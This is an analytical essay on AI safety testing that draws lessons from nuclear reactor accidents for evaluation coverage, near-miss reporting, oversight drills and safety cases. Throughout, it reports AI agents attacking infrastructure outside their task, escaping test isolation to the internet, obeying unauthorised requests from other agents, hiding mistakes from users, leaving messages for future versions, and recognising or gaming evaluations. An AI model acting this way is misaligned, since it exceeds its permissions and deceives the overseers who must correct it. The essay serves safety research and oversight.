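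Limited use inside a company can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long-running tasks. Staff who used it saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Because the release was gradual, the consequences were small. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

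Developers also search for problems without a fixed list. Anthropic's review of old transcripts worked this way in part, and OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors that try to provoke bad behaviour in other models. These auditors can find weaknesses that ordinary use and fixed tests miss. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem would occur in real use. An auditor without internet access also can't discover what a model would do online.

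### How much do the tests cover?

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that a model cannot be tested in every possible situation. After identifying a failure, the company often creates a fixed test and repeats it on later models. Its tests for GPT-6.2, a later model, check whether agents attack infrastructure outside their task and whether they carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, both of which agents had done in July. Such a suite helps detect old problems that return, but it expands mainly to cover the kinds of failure that have already occurred.

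In the 2025 paper *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi and colleagues tried to measure coverage by sorting nearly 195,000 questions from widely used AI benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that matter under the EU code. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The result applies only to public question sets. Developers also run private tests with agents, and some of those tests examine these abilities. Since developers don't publish their full test suites, outsiders cannot do the same count for the tests used to decide whether to release a model.

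Even a suite that covers every known risk may measure those risks badly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use. One reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI looked for this effect by comparing how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use. Models that were especially likely to reason about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, the opposite of what one might expect if they behaved better when tested. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was a fair guide to which models were safer, but not to how often each would misbehave.

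Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures, the "unknown unknowns", inevitably appear only once the public uses a model in ways nobody tried in the laboratory, and proposes having another model read users' reactions to find them. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes six further cases that OpenAI published in September, the earliest from October 2025. In some, models hid mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves or used websites to pass on information. OpenAI warned against treating the cases as a measure of how common such behaviour is.

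Nobody outside the company can yet say how complete that set is. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. That is an allegation, and a count of incidents would not show how many of them a test could have caught. Under the agreements ITPro describes, four outside organisations are getting access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.

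## Which reactor lessons carry over to AI testing?

Several authors think AI developers could learn from how the nuclear industry handles safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them deal with arms races, treaties and international agencies, and the work on domestic safety rules is relatively new. Critics object that AI, unlike a single-purpose nuclear weapon, is software with uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can help even if the two fields are not very similar, because it is useful to find out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

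In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the weapons analogy is useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. But she points out that AI does its harm later, when people misuse released models on a large scale. The 2026 incidents happened during testing and involved no malicious user, so in that respect they resembled a power station malfunction more than a weapon.

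The closest comparison is *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which uses Three Mile Island as one of three case studies. Normalization of deviance means that people come to accept a practice that breaks safety norms because nothing has gone wrong so far. That describes the drain pipe at Three Mile Island well, since it ran hot for so long that the crew ignored it. The paper is less accurate when it describes years of accumulated minor anomalies at the reactor, because Unit 2 had first started up only a year before the accident. It also doesn't discuss break sizes, so applying the neglect of small breaks to AI testing is an inference from the reactor record.

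### Severe tests and milder cases

For AI, the bounding argument would be that safeguards able to stop a skilled criminal can also cope with ordinary use. This is reasonable for some protections, since a filter that catches an expert's disguised request for help with a weapon will probably catch a clumsy request too. But other protections matter little in the criminal scenario and a great deal in a milder one.

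| Protection | A criminal misuses a released model | An agent meets an impossible task in an internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous requests | Essential | Often switched off, to measure the model's full ability |
| The product's instructions and software | Present | Often missing |
| Isolation of the test computers | Irrelevant | Essential |
| Staff who notice odd behaviour | Helpful | Essential |

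The right-hand column resembles a small break, in which the core depends on pumps and feedwater that hardly matter in a large break. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same shift, with the company relying mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and the model's alignment and the controls around it mattering more after release.

This lesson carries over well because it concerns the logic of the argument and doesn't depend on physics. Before skipping a scenario because they consider it milder than one already tested, developers should list the protections the scenario depends on and check that other tests have strained each one at least as much.

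Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues make a related criticism in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), though they don't base it on the history of break sizes. They say that current methods often test selectively and don't document their assumptions about which risks matter most. In their method, assessors work systematically through a model's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm.

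### How often as well as how bad

Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as factors of ten, because AI lacks the failure records needed for precise probabilities. An estimate is useful only if someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies are making that decision themselves. They contrast this with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with quantifying the risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of living.

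A small example, in which every number is invented, shows what frequency does to a test plan. A severe failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost 10,000 units, so its expected loss is 10 units a year. A milder failure happens five times a year and costs 3 units each time, for an expected loss of 15. The testers have ten months to divide between them, and every two months spent on a failure halves its frequency. If they spend *s* months on the severe one:

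remaining loss per year = 10 × (1/2)^(s/2) + 15 × (1/2)^((10 − s)/2)

| Months on severe / milder | Loss from severe | Loss from milder | Total | Total if the severe failure is ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.31 | 15.00 | 15.31 | 18.13 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.63 | 7.50 | 8.13 | 13.75 |
| 6 / 4 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 16.25 |
| 4 / 6 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 4.38 | 26.88 |
| 2 / 8 | 5.00 | 0.94 | 5.94 | 50.94 |
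| 0 / 10 | 10.00 | 0.47 | 10.47 | 100.47 |

Moving two months to the neglected failure cuts the total loss almost in half. The best plan spends about 4.4 months on the severe failure, which makes the two remaining losses equal. If the severe failure is ten times as likely, the best plan spends about 7.7 months on it.

Nobody can estimate the probability of such a rare event to within a factor of ten, so a planner has reason to spend extra time on the severe failure. Spending six months on it instead of four is worse by 0.62 units if the first estimate is right, but better by more than 10 if the higher one is. Spending all ten months on it isn't the best plan under either estimate.

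The example treats the two failures as separate, but at Three Mile Island a common fault turned into the severe accident. If half of the severe failures begin as the milder one, work on either type reduces severe failures, and the best plan spends only about 3.4 months on the severe type.

The arithmetic carries over to AI, but the frequencies are harder to obtain. A reactor's relief valve opened about as often as its settings caused it to, whereas the frequency of an AI failure depends on how often people run the model, which can change within weeks. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43. Developers should therefore record failures per run and recalculate the expected number per year whenever usage grows.

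### Near misses as test results

The AI literature itself makes the case for reporting near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that other security-critical sectors have clear criteria for what counts as an incident and include events that caused no harm. It argues that an earlier definition of an AI incident gives no clear way to decide what counts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges incident reporting partly by whether the rules explicitly cover near misses and precursors of major risks. Hatz describes a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which types of event they must report.

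Joseph Kelly made no formal report on Davis-Besse because he was not sure it was a safety problem. A clear rule requiring a report whenever a crew shut off the injection pumps during a leak would have spared him that judgement.

Barkett and colleagues suggest an anonymous, blame-free reporting system like the one American aviation uses. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors should check whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident.

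The nuclear precursor programme also estimated how likely each event had been to end in core damage. AI developers could do something similar, although this is an inference that none of these proposals spells out. When an agent escapes to the internet and does nothing harmful, its developer could estimate how often harm would follow such an escape. Reactor engineers could not rerun the Davis-Besse incident, but a developer who has kept the model, the instructions and the test environment can repeat the run and count how often it ends badly. The count will be less reliable if the outcome depended on outside websites or other agents.

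Sharing such results between companies is harder. In the opinion piece *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), David Victor, a professor of public policy, recommends the model of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The industry founded the institute after Three Mile Island so that experts from each company could inspect the others' plants. Victor sits on its advisory board. He told KPBS, in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, that the companies had realised they were "all hostages of each other", since a bad accident at one would destroy public confidence in all of them.

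Victor concedes that the two industries are not perfectly alike, and that few AI companies will want to lend their best engineers or risk losing trade secrets. The industries may differ more than he allows. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so sharing a lesson with another utility did them little harm. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival may learn how a model works from a detailed account of a failure.

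### The people who supervise

Reactor analysts left operators out of their calculations, and some AI safety arguments similarly give too little attention to the people and systems that oversee a model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning deceive its overseers while pursuing its own goals. The reviewers found that the argument did not adequately describe the setting in which the model would be used, including how it would be overseen. They also wanted evidence about the organisation as well as the model.

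A test suite that followed the reactor lesson would also test the people who supervise AI agents. Testers could stage misbehaviour among ordinary agent runs without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long the staff take to notice and whether they stop the right run. Instructors do the same in plant simulators when they don't tell operators about an accident in advance, though applying the practice to AI is an inference.

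The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends live monitoring that alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically. Such a system needs a drill too, because an alert is of little use if the recipient misjudges it, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026.

This lesson transfers better than most, since people misread evidence in similar ways in control rooms and software companies. But the crew at Three Mile Island had well over an hour to correct its mistake, while an agent can do damage within seconds. When failures happen that fast, the automatic pause has to stop the agent without waiting for a person, much as a reactor's emergency cooling must start by itself in a large break.

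### Predictions before results

Reactor engineers learned from blind predictions how far to trust their codes, and the equivalent for AI takes little effort. Before a test starts, the team writes down what it expects the model to do, what would count as a surprise, and how someone would detect it. If the UK AI Security Institute had written down that its agents would use the internet only to fetch tools, and had checked the network traffic against that, the first exception would have counted as a failed prediction on the day it happened instead of three days later.

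Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to document their assumptions, which is a step in this direction, but the comparison with blind prediction is an inference and holds only in part. The LOFT analysts could trace RELAP4's error to one part of its calculation, but a wrong forecast about an AI model can rarely be traced to a faulty formula, because it usually rests on earlier models and the team's judgement. A series of recorded forecasts would still show how often that judgement fails, which matters most for scenarios nobody has tested.

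### Safety cases

Another proposal from reactor practice is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace it to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They support using it for AI but think the AI versions leave out most of what makes it work. In established industries, engineers develop the case from the first design until they retire the system. The AI versions are mostly arguments, made just before release, that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in test flights.

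Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have changed the meaning of "safety case". They argue that a safety case should show that a system meets a limit already set, but Google DeepMind's framework used one to set the limit. They also think that tests of general ability provide little evidence about safety in a particular use, and that borrowing the term can mislead officials into thinking an AI system meets an engineering standard. This criticism would be weaker if developers published their limits before testing.

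OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that AI's unpredictable new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run of a certain type continues. These guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or after release, but in November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

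Before 1979, every American nuclear plant had a long document arguing that it could withstand its design-basis accidents, and these documents shared the blind spot about operators. A safety case can have the same fault if its writers share the same assumptions. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case followed an approach they credit to the systems engineer Nancy Leveson and tried to show that the system was unsafe, which guards against the writers' wish to confirm their own argument. Reviewers who did this for reactors could have asked what would happen if the crew turned off the pumps.

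A test or a document may also be the wrong remedy. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a lesson from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, that safety devices added to an unsafe design can fail in exceptional circumstances, and argues that developers should build alignment into training from the start. After Three Mile Island, the Babcock & Wilcox plants changed their pressure settings so that the relief valve rarely opened. Cutting AI test computers off from the internet is a similar change, because it removes a path to harm whether or not a test would have found it.

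### Where the comparison fails

A reactor obeys conservation laws, so a code can track where the water and heat go even in an accident that nobody has tested. Engineers can also test a few break sizes and estimate the results for sizes in between. These estimates can be wrong, as when a 5 percent break left less water in Semiscale than a 10 percent one, but engineers know where to put the next test. AI behaviour has no comparable scale. A model may act quite differently on two tasks that look almost the same, and nobody can calculate how it would act on tasks in between. Developers can still vary some things in steps, such as the length of a task or the number of attempts.

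Engineers can also analyze a plant part by part, combining the failure rates of its valves and pumps. Wisakanto and colleagues write that modern AI models are hard to analyze this way, and that to a traditional risk assessor, a model resembles a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which a reactor test rig cannot do. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of a coding agent that detects patterns in how a contest scores its work and adapts to them, so that its results overstate its ability. In October 2025 a Fortune headline reported that Anthropic's newest Claude model knew when it was being evaluated. OpenAI's training guidelines advise developers to track such recognition and set limits that block further progress. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a pump, and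 developers also need evidence from real use.

AI models also change within months, so a test result may apply to a model that the company has already replaced. The LOFT results remained useful for decades because the plants they applied to kept running. Repeating an AI test costs far less than repeating a reactor test, which makes up for some of this if developers rerun the whole suite and question the old assumptions each time.

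The lack of a long operating record is a subtler problem. AI models have been in wide use for only a few years, but they complete enormous numbers of tasks. The mathematics behind the 59 runs of a reactor code gives a rule for clean records. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a developer needs about three million runs without one:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

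A large company could manage that, but the rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use. Runs aren't independent if agents leave messages for one another, and they may not resemble future use once there is a new model or tool.

### Should testing stay on the severe scenarios?

Developers have good reason to keep most of their testing effort on severe harms they already anticipate. A company can apologise for a common failure, fix it and learn from it, but it may get no second chance after helping someone release a dangerous virus. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from and too unclear for anyone to learn from. Tests for severe harms also need scarce specialists and long preparation, while ordinary users find many of the milder failures for free. The reactor record lends some support too, since the early Semiscale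 tests of large breaks found a weakness in emergency cooling.

But somebody has to look for milder failures and act on them. Anthropic's earliest break-ins went unnoticed for about three months, and the warning from Davis-Besse stayed in the manufacturer's files. A common failure can also be the start of a severe one. Testing the severe scenario as experts imagined it may then miss how it actually starts, because the test puts little strain on the protections that matter in the first few minutes.

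Severe scenarios should probably keep the larger share of testing effort where the harm would be irreversible, but a modest share for common scenarios can still help a great deal. Some of those tests cost little. For example, testers can give agents an impossible task in a securely isolated environment and record what they try, which requires no new specialists. OpenAI accidentally ran something close to this test in July 2026, but without secure isolation and without counting the attempts to get out.
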